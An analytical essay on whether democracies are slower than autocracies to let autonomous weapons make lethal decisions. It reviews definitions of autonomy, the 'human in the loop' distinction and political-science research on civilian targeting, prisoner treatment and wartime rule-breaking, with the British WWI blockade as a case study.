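# Does a state's regime type predict how willing it is to let machines decide to kill?

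## What is being claimed, and what counts as delegating a lethal decision?

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions have existed for decades. Many navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on an automatic setting, and Israel's Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s, could detect an enemy radar and attack it by itself. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, estimated that about forty militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. More recently, cameras and image-recognition software have let cheap drones tell a truck from a tank, so machines can now make choices that once required human sight.

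Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). Since 2014 diplomats have discussed limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of the argument depends on a guess about which states will go furthest, and many people expect democracies to keep humans in charge of killing for longer than autocracies will. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, expressed a version of this worry to an Army audience in August 2016, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He expected other countries to get comparable technology and to be "much more ruthless" with it, which could leave the United States at a disadvantage.

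Testing that guess takes a measure of delegation and a measure of regime, and both are harder to come by than they look.

### The steps of a lethal decision

A lethal decision is the choice to apply deadly force to a particular target at a particular time. In practice it is a series of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. Someone finds a possible target, identifies it, chooses it over other targets and over doing nothing, approves the attack, and strikes. Until the last moment, someone may also be able to call off the attack. Delegating a lethal decision means letting a machine do some or all of these steps.

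A pilot can steer a small attack drone by video over a radio link. While the link is good, she does everything herself: she searches a tree line, makes out a vehicle, judges that it belongs to the enemy and is worth a drone, gets permission, and dives. She can still swerve away if a farmer walks into the picture. If the enemy jams the radio, she can lose control of the drone.

The mildest remedy is software that locks on to the target the pilot has marked and holds course for the final stretch. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in striking a target), had guidance of this kind, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A human has still found, identified and chosen the target. But the machine carries out the strike and, less obviously, also takes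 over the power to call it off, because once the link is dead no human can intervene to spare the farmer.

A stronger remedy is to let software do part of the choosing. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, pilots picked the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones also carried software that could adjust course after losing the signal, rank what the camera saw and detonate on impact. In the most autonomous case, a crew launches the drone into a jammed area with only a description of what to attack, and software does everything after the launch. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition, can reportedly work like this.

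General David Perkins, who ran the US Army's training and doctrine, answered Kendall that none of this was new in principle. An artillery shell is autonomous once it leaves the tube, he said, and the gunner can do nothing if a school bus drives in front of it. The comparison is fair for calling off an attack but poor for choosing a target, since a shell comes down roughly where the gunner aimed and does not search the area for something else to hit. Kendall's own hard case falls in between. It is a missile whose seeker searches a few hundred square metres, picks out the armoured vehicle there and attacks it. He asked whether that was meaningful human control but did not answer.

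A human's choice of target can also become outdated before the attack. In a scenario published in Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Someone chose the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice covers each tank the drones now hunt individually. So besides asking whether a human approved the attack, one has to ask how narrowly they described the target, how long before the attack they did so, and whether anyone could still have stopped it.

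Human control over attacks is usually described by a person's place in the "loop". With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless someone vetoes it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or vetoes attacks. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the distinction between "on" and "out" as one of degree. It classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a fixed area as out of the loop because the gun selects and engages targets by itself, even though its commander can switch it off. How much a veto matters depends on the time available to use it, which may be only a second or two against incoming rockets.

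### Whose definition?

Official definitions are a bad guide to which lethal decisions states delegate. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation, even when an operator is watching and can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this definition covers missile interceptors and even landmines. Until recently, Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a bar so high that the ministry could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood think political convenience shaped the British wording, which suggests that declarations, including those of democracies, are a poor basis for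 ranking states.

The CCW's expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition that covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, since debris from a weapon built to destroy equipment can also kill.

Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators keep saying it does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the American mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

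What a state lets its weapons do is better evidence of its willingness to delegate than what the weapons can do. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", and in 2023 its chief executive said that the operator must still approve each attack. A state that owns such a weapon but makes its crews approve every shot has shown restraint, while a state's lack of the software is not evidence of either restraint or willingness. Kendall described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed, but then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said.

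### When approval is a formality

A human can be in the loop and still decide very little. Armies increasingly use decision support, software that proposes targets or attacks for a person to approve. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats systems that nominate targets separately from autonomous weapons. That is right for many purposes, because a person must still approve the attack. But whether that person makes a difference depends on working conditions that no definition mentions.

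Time is the most obvious of them. Suppose software proposes a thousand targets in a day and one officer has eight hours to review them. The officer has less than half a minute for each, enough to check that a name and a location are present, but not that the software has identified the right man. The officer may also see only the evidence that the software selected, with no independent evidence to check it against. Incentives can also favor approval. An officer who rejects a target that turns out to be a rocket crew takes the blame alone, but if the officer approves a wrong target, part of the blame falls on the software. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, describes how people shift from making decisions to monitoring a system that acts as automation grows, and how monitoring gets harder as the system becomes more autonomous.

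A very low rate of refusal is weak evidence that human approval is a formality, because good software would produce one too. Better evidence is how long reviewers take, what they can consult besides the machine's own case for the attack, and whether they ever stop an attack for a reason the machine did not supply. By that standard, decision-support software with a hurried reviewer can delegate more of the lethal decision than a drone that homes in on a tank its pilot picked out ten seconds earlier, even though only the drone looks like an autonomous weapon.

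### Regime type

Regime type is how rulers gain and keep power. Polity, a long-running American dataset, scores each state every year from −10 to 10, according to how it picks its chief executive, how far other institutions constrain that person, and how open political competition is. By convention, states scoring 6 or above count as democracies, those scoring −6 or below as autocracies, and those in between as mixed regimes, or anocracies. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based in Gothenburg, surveys country experts and sorts states into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair. A liberal democracy has free and fair elections, as well as courts, a legislature and civil liberties that bind the government between elections.

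The choice of regime measure matters because the expected link between regime type and delegating lethal decisions depends on courts and the press at least as much as on elections. Polity measures courts and the press only indirectly. V-Dem's top category, liberal democracy, fits better but leaves out some important cases, such as Israel, which V-Dem moved to electoral democracy in its assessment of 2023.

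"Autocracy" is a cruder label than "democracy." The political scientist Barbara Geddes sorted dictatorships by whether a ruling party, the officer corps or one man actually holds power, and these types differ greatly. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out of office and mostly kept their own jobs. The Argentine junta of 1976 to 1983 repeatedly replaced its presidents. Kim Il Sung, who filled high office with relatives and purged the rest, faced no comparable risk. So a party boss or a general may have an audience that can remove him, much as a prime minister has, though its members need not care how many foreigners he kills. A one-man ruler also depends on his soldiers and fears them in a way that the leaders of a party state may not. A study that compares "democracies" with "autocracies" averages over these differences.

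### The claim, premise by premise

Put as strongly as possible, the argument that democracies will be slower to delegate runs as follows.

1. Democratic leaders answer to voters, legislatures, courts and a free press, under laws that bind the leaders themselves. Autocrats answer to far fewer people.
2. These audiences find out when their own forces kill unlawfully, and they make leaders pay for it.
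3. Machines that decide to kill will kill unlawfully more often than people do, or will leave leaders with less of a defence, since no officer can explain why the machine fired.
4. Leaders foresee this. A democracy will therefore keep humans deciding for longer than an autocracy with the same technology and the same enemies.

The first premise is reasonable, though some autocrats have audiences too. The second is weaker than it sounds. The people a state kills in war are mostly foreigners, who can't vote there. The settings that matter (how confident the software must be before it proposes a person as a target, and how many seconds a reviewer gets) are usually secret, which makes a scandal less likely.

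The third premise depends on how well the technology performs. If machines make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, the same courts and newspapers would push governments to use them, and a minister may have to explain why the army sent a nineteen-year-old instead. The fourth premise assumes that leaders make the decision. In a long war, a drone unit trying to overcome jamming and a programmer advising it by phone may make it instead.

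### Who has argued it

The best-known statement about autocracies came from Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, in a speech at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He was promoting a plan to regain America's technical lead through artificial intelligence and autonomy, and he quoted the Russian chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, on a coming "fully roboticized unit". According to the transcript, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he offered "a hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link, do not trust them, and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he said Soviet planners had meant their "reconnaissance strike complex" to be completely automated.

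That is one planned system from one state, and Soviet planners might have automated it whatever they thought of their conscripts, because they worried about reacting fast enough to NATO. Work's reasoning also differs from the four premises above, because it separates regimes by whether rulers trust their soldiers and does not involve voters or courts. He thought this trust gave the Americans a military advantage, and he added that competition might push authoritarian armies to give their people more initiative. He also did not rule out machine decisions by the United States. He said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but that against an attack at machine speed "we want to have a machine that can protect us".

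The other half of the case, democratic restraint, came up a year and a half earlier, around the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Some participants argued that robots would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers because robots do not panic, take revenge or rape. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replied on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that states order many atrocities. She cited Dara Cohen's data on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009, which include reports of rape by state forces in 67 of the wars. A soldier may refuse such an order, but a robot would not. Carpenter quoted Human Rights Watch, which wrote that a leader with such weapons "would be free of the fear that armed forces would resist" being sent against certain targets.

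Zack Beauchamp, a journalist who had followed the meeting, accepted this for dictatorships but not for democracies. In a passage Carpenter quotes in her reply, he wrote that democratic countries generally do not launch extermination campaigns and at least nominally try to punish abuses by their troops. Their robots could therefore eliminate crimes committed in rage or by rogue soldiers without adding crimes ordered by the state.

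Carpenter questioned whether Beauchamp's premise about democracies was true. On her reading of quantitative research by the political scientists Alexander Downes and James Morrow, democracies are no less likely than dictatorships to target civilians in war, and may be more likely. Beauchamp had reasoned from what democracies are supposed to be like, but after her reply, anyone making his argument needed some evidence about how democracies fight.

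Her evidence does not settle the question of delegation, and neither of them said it did. They were arguing about what a state would do with robots once it had them, which is separate from how soon it would let them kill without asking a human. People ordered the burning of Tokyo in March 1945, and people carried it out. A democracy can be ruthless about whom it kills and still insist that officers do the choosing, while one that is scrupulous about civilians may hand the choice to software to protect them. Carpenter's evidence can weaken the second premise, however. If democratic publics do not punish the deliberate killing of foreign civilians, it is hard to see why they would punish a machine's mistakes.

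### The rival accounts

A rival claim is that democracies are more willing than other states to let machines decide to kill. Sauer and Schornig (2020), in *Killer Drones*, argue that the interests and norms which theorists credit for keeping democracies peaceful also make unmanned systems especially appealing to them. A government that has to justify every dead soldier will pay a great deal for a weapon that risks none. Relying on these systems, they add, may make democracies more war-prone. If they are right, democracies should adopt early and spend heavily, above all for wars of choice in which their publics tolerate few losses. Public support for machine decisions should also rise when people learn that the machines save their own troops. But a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so the wish to avoid casualties doesn't by itself explain why a machine should take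 over the pilot's decisions. There has to be another reason, such as jamming or a shortage of pilots.

A second account is that autocrats are keener to delegate, for the reasons that Work and Human Rights Watch gave. Like the original claim, it puts autocracies ahead, but it attributes this to distrust of soldiers rather than to a lack of democratic accountability, so the two make different predictions. If accountability explains the difference, courts, parliaments and newspapers should visibly block or delay weapons in democracies, and autocracies of every sort should move at much the same pace. If distrust explains it, autocracies should differ among themselves. Personal rulers who fear their own officers should go first, perhaps with weapons for use at home, while a party state with a loyal army might behave much as a democracy does.

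In the last rival explanation, regime type plays no role, and states delegate when they have the engineers to do it and an enemy that makes slowness fatal. If so, delegation should appear first where reaction times are shortest, as in missile defence, under every kind of government. A state should also loosen its rules when the enemy starts jamming, not when its constitution changes. Kendall's fear rests partly on this logic, since he expected the software to spread to everyone. Most of the history of air defence also fits this explanation, so it is the one that others must outperform.

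The claim that regime type "predicts" delegation challenges that last account in particular. It means that, between two states of similar wealth and technical skill that face similar threats, knowing which one is the democracy helps to guess which one leaves less to a human. A simple count of early adopters cannot show this, because rich countries build advanced weapons first and many rich countries are democracies. Democracies would look eager in such a count even if their politics had held them back. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) warned of a related distortion in the debate, which had concentrated on wealthy democracies, above all the United States, and might be missing trends elsewhere.

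Secrecy also skews the record. The United States publishes its directive, and American journalists and lawyers debate it in public. Most of what is known about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Delegation by democracies is probably easier to see than delegation by autocracies, which the public learns about mostly from enemies with a reason to exaggerate it.

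## Do democracies spare civilians in war more than autocracies do?

Carpenter's reply to Beauchamp relied on a few political scientists who had coded how states behaved in interstate wars over a century or more. Their work tests the premise that voters, courts and newspapers hold democratic leaders accountable for unlawful killing. If they do, democracies should have killed fewer civilians than other states in similar wars.

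Theorists had two reasons to expect democracies to spare civilians more than autocracies do. Some pointed to values, arguing that people under democratic rule get used to tolerance and legal limits and expect their army to respect those limits too. Others pointed to institutions, because leaders who face voters will try to avoid long wars, and short wars kill fewer civilians. But voters also throw out leaders who lose, so a prime minister whose war is going badly may have more reason than a dictator to try whatever might win it, including starving or bombing enemy civilians.

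### Counting the dead

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) recorded whether each state in the interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 had adopted civilian victimization, a deliberate or indiscriminate military strategy that kills large numbers of civilians. He left out states he judged unable to kill enemy civilians, since sparing them would not show restraint. Two circumstances made this strategy more likely. In wars of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down, governments grow desperate to win and to save their own soldiers. Plans to annex enemy land give the invader a motive to kill or drive out the people who live there. Either circumstance can arise under any kind of government, but in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes concluded that democracies had been especially likely to target civilians when they were desperate.

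Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, studied numbers of dead rather than strategies, covering wars between 1900 and 2003. He found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. They killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, perhaps more. He found little support for the idea that democratic values save civilians. He found more support for the institutional argument, since accountable leaders seemed to become deadlier when wars dragged on. But he did not find support for the other half of that argument, that democracies choose easy wars that end before many civilians die.

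Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied the same period and found no effect of regime type on the number of civilians a state killed intentionally. Besides the regime score, their model included treaty membership, war aims, the length of the war, the balance of military power, population, cultural differences, and the share of the war spent on attrition or fighting guerrillas. States that fought wars of attrition, fought guerrillas, had expansive aims or were in long wars killed significantly more civilians. Signing the Hague or Geneva conventions made no difference, even for democracies and even when both sides had signed.

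Downes disagrees with Valentino's team about democracies, but both find that the kind of war a state is in best predicts how many civilians it kills.

Democratic accountability protects people, but mainly those who can vote. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer of their own soldiers and civilians in wars from 1900 to 2005, which they attributed to pressure on leaders from citizens. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (2007), which covers massacres from 1820 to 1998, including those that governments committed at home, fits this pattern loosely. Very democratic states were less likely to have massacres, although the risk did not fall steadily with each step towards democracy. The evidence that accountability protects foreigners is much weaker.

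### Prisoners and written rules

The main evidence for democratic restraint concerns prisoners of war. In 2012 the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace published a study of how captors treated prisoners in 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003. He rated each captor low, medium or high on six kinds of abuse: execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced conscription, hard labour, and poor housing and food. A captor's overall rating was its worst rating. Like Downes, he left out states that had no opportunity to abuse prisoners, in this case because they had captured nobody or because a stronger ally set their policy.

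Wallace counted a state as a democracy if it scored 7 or more on Polity before the war. With other factors at their averages, a democracy was less than half as likely as another state to reach the highest level of prisoner abuse. A war of attrition made that level about twice as likely, and a plan to annex territory about three times as likely. But a quarter of the democracies were fairly brutal, and just under a quarter of the autocracies treated their prisoners fairly well. The coding is also rough, since research assistants who independently coded cases from the same sources agreed about 70 percent of the time.

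James Morrow, the other political scientist Carpenter cited, asked more broadly whether states keep the rules they sign. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference for other states. He reads a democracy's ratification as a signal that it means to comply. If so, the treaty may only show which democracies would have complied anyway. Still, if a treaty on autonomous weapons came into force, a democracy's ratification would be better evidence of its plans than an autocracy's.

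Compliance also varies by the type of rule, and states broke rules more often where individuals had more scope to break them. A gas attack needs factories, special shells and orders from high up, whereas a single soldier can shoot a civilian. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, wrote that states had generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons, that limits on targeting civilians had generally failed, and that rules on prisoners had a mixed record. In *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow found that the protection of civilians had the worst record of the issues he compared. This helps to reconcile his findings with those of Valentino and colleagues. A democracy's signature may predict good compliance with the laws of war as a whole but nothing about its treatment of civilians, where democracies and autocracies alike do badly.

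### Why the answers differ

Researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. In a hypothetical set of ten democracies and ten autocracies, each in a separate war, seven states in each group kill 1,000 civilians apiece. The other three democracies kill 100,000 each. Of the other three autocracies, two kill 10,000 each and one kills five million.

By Downes's threshold of 50,000, the democracies look worse, with three offenders to the autocracies' one. By total deaths, the autocracies look far worse, with about five million against about 300,000. Valentino and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of deaths, which keeps one enormous massacre from dominating the result, and on that scale the two groups have almost the same average. The same twenty wars can therefore support all three conclusions, and quoting only one of them implies a judgment about which kind of killing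 matters most.

Valentino and colleagues thought it hard to say exactly why their results differed from Downes's, because he had built a separate dataset, but they named three differences that could matter. He recorded whether a state victimized civilians, while they estimated how many died. He also recorded a war's strategy as a yes or no, while they used the share of the war that a state spent on each strategy. The Boers, for example, fought conventionally for some months and then as guerrillas for about 70 percent of the Boer War, and a yes-or-no variable can record only one of the two. Finally, he dropped states that he judged unable to kill civilians. They thought this risky, since a state that has killed no civilians can look incapable for that reason.

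These datasets contain few wars, and democracies fought in only some of them, so "no effect" means that any difference was too small or too uneven to detect, not that none exists. The two world wars also carry a lot of weight, especially in the analysis by Valentino and colleagues, which split each of them into several fronts. Their results held when they left the world wars out. Results that use a threshold of 50,000 deaths are probably more sensitive to which wars are included, because few wars kill that many civilians and the bloodiest ones supply much of the evidence.

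Democracies rarely fight each other, so a democracy's enemy is usually an autocracy or a mixed regime. Strachan (2008), a historian of war at Oxford, argued in *Victims of War*, his review of Downes's book, that this was itself a cause of civilian deaths. Britain blockaded Germany in the First World War partly in the hope that hungry people would overthrow the Kaiser, and the Allies hoped for something similar when they bombed Germany in 1944. On this account, the enemy's regime type made democracies more ruthless in the world wars. According to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a state can be induced to spare civilians if it expects enough pressure from third countries that might step in to punish it. A small autocracy with democratic patrons could then behave better than its own institutions would suggest.

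If democracies seldom fight to annex land, and annexation leads to massacres, then democracy saves civilians by keeping states out of wars of conquest. A model that controls for war aims misses this benefit because it compares conquering democracies with conquering autocracies. It would therefore understate democracy's total effect on civilian deaths. The comparison is still the right one for studying delegation, where the question is what two states let machines decide when they face the same kind of war.

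### How a regime effect can vanish

For decades, scholars of counterinsurgency held that democracies are especially prone to lose wars against guerrillas, because their publics hate casualties, their leaders face elections and their press reports freely. France's withdrawal from Algeria and the American withdrawal from Vietnam seemed to support this view.

Lyall's *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010) found two faults in this research. Most of the studies looked only at democracies, so they couldn't show that autocracies did any better. Democracies and autocracies also tend to fight different wars. Democracies typically fight guerrillas as occupiers abroad, in wars they chose, while most autocracies fight rebels at home. Occupiers can withdraw when a war becomes too expensive, an option that governments fighting at home don't have.

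Lyall collected cases of insurgency from 1800 to 2005 and matched democratic cases with nondemocratic ones that were similar in other respects that might affect the result. For France in Algeria, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan would be a better match than a dictator putting down a revolt in his own capital, and the Soviets, like the French, left. After matching, Lyall found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war.

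He was studying who wins wars and how long they last, so his result does not bear directly on civilians or machines. But it shows how easily a difference between kinds of war can be mistaken for a difference between kinds of government, and the same mistake could be made about autonomous weapons. A rich democracy that flies drones over a distant country with no air defences has a clear radio link and little reason to give up control, while an autocracy fighting a trench war next door under heavy jamming has a strong reason to. If the democracy kept humans making the decision to kill and the autocracy did not, jamming would explain the difference as well as regime type would. Russia and Ukraine are a closer match because they face each other's jamming in the same war, but they differ in size, and Russia invaded Ukraine.

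Matching can balance only what someone has measured, and it discards cases that have no good match, which is a problem when there are few cases to begin with. An omitted variable, wealth, could also explain Wallace's finding on prisoners. His main model includes each state's share of the combined strength of everyone in the war, but not its wealth per head. Wealth could matter because most democracies are rich, poor housing and food count as abuse in his scheme, and a captor's overall score is its worst score. He reported that the result survived checks for effects specific to particular countries, wars and regimes, so wealth is only a possible explanation.

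### Have democracies changed?

A fair objection to all these numbers is that they come largely from earlier wars. Strachan summarizes Downes as claiming that until about 1970, at least, a democracy was as likely to target civilians as any other regime. Since then democracies have acquired guided bombs, military lawyers, and publics that see the results of an air strike the same evening. In September 2008 General David McKiernan, the American who commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, said that "one civilian casualty is too many". It is hard to imagine an Allied air commander saying that in 1944. *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians* (Kinsella 2008), a review of Downes's book, opens with McKiernan's remark.

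The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* presents a current version of the objection. It argues that democracies often use precision weapons under rules of engagement, legal review and programmes to limit civilian harm, while autocrats, who need not fear free elections, independent courts or open media, use the same weapons to put pressure on whole societies. If that is right, better technology has widened the gap between regimes, and averages over a century would not show it.

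In his 2007 article, Downes did not find that democracies killed fewer civilians in more recent wars. In his book, he examined the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where civilians died but were not the intended targets. He argued that the Americans and their allies could win without giving up their principles because they quickly defeated much weaker armies. It was uncertain whether they would show the same restraint against a strong enemy.

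This answer is hard to confirm or refute, because democracies have rarely fought long wars against equals since 1970. Their recent record could mean that they have become more humane or that their wars have been easier. Israel's war in Gaza, against a much weaker enemy that it did not beat quickly, suggests that a war's length may matter more than the enemy's weakness. Valentino and colleagues' results on long wars and guerrillas also suggest this. Wallace's data on prisoners do not show a general improvement either. The highest level of abuse was 44 percent more likely in wars after 1949 than in earlier ones. Democracies' advantage over autocracies seemed larger in the later period, but the increase was not statistically significant.

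The Loop's claim is more relevant here than the counts of dead because it concerns how a state decides to attack, with lawyers and rules of engagement, and delegation would change that process. But democracies built these procedures mostly in wars they could survive losing. In such a war, an officer has time to call a lawyer when the target is a house in Helmand and the aircraft can circle for an hour.

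### From dead civilians to machine decisions

A state can kill civilians without delegating the decision to machines, as the burning of Tokyo showed. A government's past willingness to kill civilians is therefore poor evidence of how willing it will be to let machines decide to kill.

The record is, however, evidence of how well rules hold under pressure. The rule against deliberately killing civilians is one of the strongest in warfare, written into treaties, military manuals and some version of nearly every moral tradition. Democracies still dropped it in long wars, about as readily as autocracies did. The idea that a human should approve each attack is far younger and weaker, and American policy does not require it. The temptation to drop it is also stronger, because a drone that keeps flying after the enemy jams its radio destroys its target that same day, whereas it is doubtful, as Downes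 notes, that bombing or starving civilians wins wars. If courts and voters could not protect the stronger rule, it is not clear why they would protect the weaker one when breaking it has a more obvious advantage.

The comparison may be unfair to democracies, because dropping human approval need not be a moral failure. Nobody is worse off if software rather than a pilot steers a drone into a tank. But that also makes delegation easier to defend to voters, so it gives no reason to expect more resistance to delegation in a democracy at war.

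Downes's explanation for civilian victimization applies poorly to autonomous weapons because it is mostly about coercion, in which a desperate government kills civilians in the hope that the other side will give up. Letting a machine choose targets gives an army speed, or makes up for lost radio links and missing pilots, but it does not coerce anybody. Desperation may still push states to use such weapons for those practical benefits.

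The datasets also provide little information about accidental deaths, the kind that machines are most likely to cause, for example by misidentifying a bus. Valentino and colleagues counted intentional killing. To estimate accidental deaths from Downes's data, Carpenter, in *Tallying Collateral Damage*, had to add up the civilians killed by states that Downes had not coded as targeting them. She called the result very conservative, and it is, because it leaves out accidental deaths caused by states that also killed civilians on purpose. Nobody in this literature has shown whether democracies cause fewer accidents than autocracies in similar wars, or whether democratic publics punish their governments more for them.

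Governments decide to starve or bomb a population during a war, often in cabinet. But they write many of the rules for weapons in peacetime, when lawyers, legislators and journalists have time to object and no soldiers are dying for lack of a faster drone. The wartime record is therefore no guide to how they write those rules. Democracies could quite possibly enter a war with stricter limits than autocracies on letting machines decide to kill, and then loosen them just as fast. That would fit everything Downes and Valentino's team found.

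### Are prisoners the better comparison?

Delegating attack decisions to machines resembles the treatment of prisoners in at least one way, because both depend a good deal on procedures that commanders can check. Prisoners stay in camps for months, where an inspector can count the rations, while a soldier on patrol in a village at night is much harder to watch. A rule about who approves an attack may be even easier to supervise than the treatment of prisoners, because software can log every target, who approved it and how many seconds they took, and headquarters can set the same limits for every unit.

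If Morrow is right that states keep rules better where individuals have less scope to break them, rules on delegating the decision to kill to machines might be among the better-kept ones. *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book in the New Rambler Review, quotes him as saying that when two countries have both ratified a treaty, each expects the other to comply "up to the limits of their control". Better control should therefore make an army's conduct a clearer sign of its government's wishes.

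Chae makes a related argument about civil wars in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*. Chae argues that weak armies lose control of their soldiers, who grow more desperate and attack people indiscriminately. But Chae calls military capacity a double-edged sword, since a disciplined army doesn't protect civilians if the government wants them dead. Software can likewise help or harm civilians, because it will follow a strict rule or a loose one equally consistently on every flight.

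Wallace's result probably reflects government policy more than supervision, though. He deliberately left aside the acts of individual guards, and his highest category is for widespread, systematic abuse that the state approved. The most likely reason democracies held back is that the enemy held prisoners too. A country that starves its captives can expect its own captured soldiers to starve. Where both sides held prisoners, democracies were 19 percentage points less likely to commit the worst abuse, a statistically significant difference. Where they did not, the effect of democracy was not statistically significant. Wallace suggested that this might explain why democracies treat prisoners better than they treat civilians. They fight mostly abroad, where the enemy can capture their soldiers but can seldom reach their cities.

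Wallace also found results that fear of retaliation explains less well. Democracies abused prisoners less, by 18 percentage points, even when the enemy was already abusing prisoners, although they may have feared making things worse. In wars of attrition, where Downes found democracies so hard on civilians, democracies were if anything less abusive of prisoners than other states. That difference was not significant, and none of the models that let the effect of democracy vary with circumstances fitted the data significantly better than the simple model. But if the difference is real, it is the best sign in this literature that a democracy's rules can hold in a long and losing war.

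The threat of retaliation can protect prisoners of war because each side holds some of the other's soldiers. A state that lets its drones choose their own targets faces no similar threat. Its enemy could let its own drones choose too, but it would want to do that anyway once it had the software and the jamming got bad enough. An enemy can also usually learn how its captured soldiers are being treated, through letters, escapes and neutral inspectors, but it has almost no way of learning that a reviewer in a distant headquarters now spends ten seconds on each target instead of ten minutes.

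## What do democracies do when they are losing?

Downes argues that governments keep their rules against attacking civilians while they expect a quick victory, and drop them when that expectation fails. The opening campaign does not end the war, the front settles into attrition, and losses mount for months without bringing victory closer. Leaders begin to fear defeat, and those who face voters also fear that bereaved families may vote against them. They then reconsider starving or bombing enemy civilians, which might force the other side to quit. Even if it doesn't, it lets the state fight on while losing fewer of its own soldiers.

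All of this can happen to a dictatorship too. A dictator who loses a war may also lose his life, so he has reason to be desperate. In a democracy, voters also want to limit casualties among their own soldiers, which would explain why democracies looked especially likely to target civilians in bad wars in Downes's regressions. This wish to save soldiers is the part of his argument that applies to autonomous weapons, since a drone that picks its own target may spare a soldier from having to get close enough to pick it.

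### Britain's hunger blockade

Downes tested the argument on the British blockade of Germany in the First World War. In August 1914 British ministers expected a short war, in which the navy would cut off Germany's war materials while the French and Russian armies did most of the fighting. The law of the sea then let a navy seize arms bound for an enemy, but food only if it was meant for the enemy's forces. The naval powers had set out these rules in a declaration signed in London in 1909. Britain had never ratified the declaration, but the government announced that it would follow it, with changes that already made food somewhat easier to seize.

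By the end of November 1914, the British army in France had lost about 90,000 men killed, wounded or missing, roughly as many as had crossed the Channel in August. In February 1915 Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around the British Isles. On 11 March Britain ordered its navy to stop all goods going to or from Germany, including food, and ministers called this a reprisal. In July 1916, as the Somme offensive began, they fully abandoned the 1909 Declaration of London, which limited what a blockading navy could seize. Estimates of German civilian deaths from hunger and the illnesses it caused range from about 400,000 to more than 750,000.

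The order of events fits Downes's argument, but other facts complicate it. British naval planners had studied how to strangle Germany's economy for years before 1914, so the long war mainly weakened the objections to an idea they already had. Ministers had less to fear from voters than from defeat and from rivals in the House of Commons, because Parliament kept postponing the general election due by early 1916. Desperation cannot explain why the Allies kept up the blockade after the armistice of November 1918 and let food in only from March 1919.

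Ministers ended the old rule gradually. They widened the list of goods the navy could seize, then retaliated, then discarded the declaration, and at each step they could say that they had changed little. A rule that a human must approve each attack could weaken in the same way, with software taking over the last hundred metres of a drone's flight and later the last kilometre.

### Submarines and mines

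The blockade broke a rule about whom a state may harm. Two other cases concern rules about how a weapon may be used, which is closer to the question of letting machines decide to kill.

Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917. When President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war that April, he called the German campaign "a warfare against mankind". In 1930 and 1936 the United States signed agreements that required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

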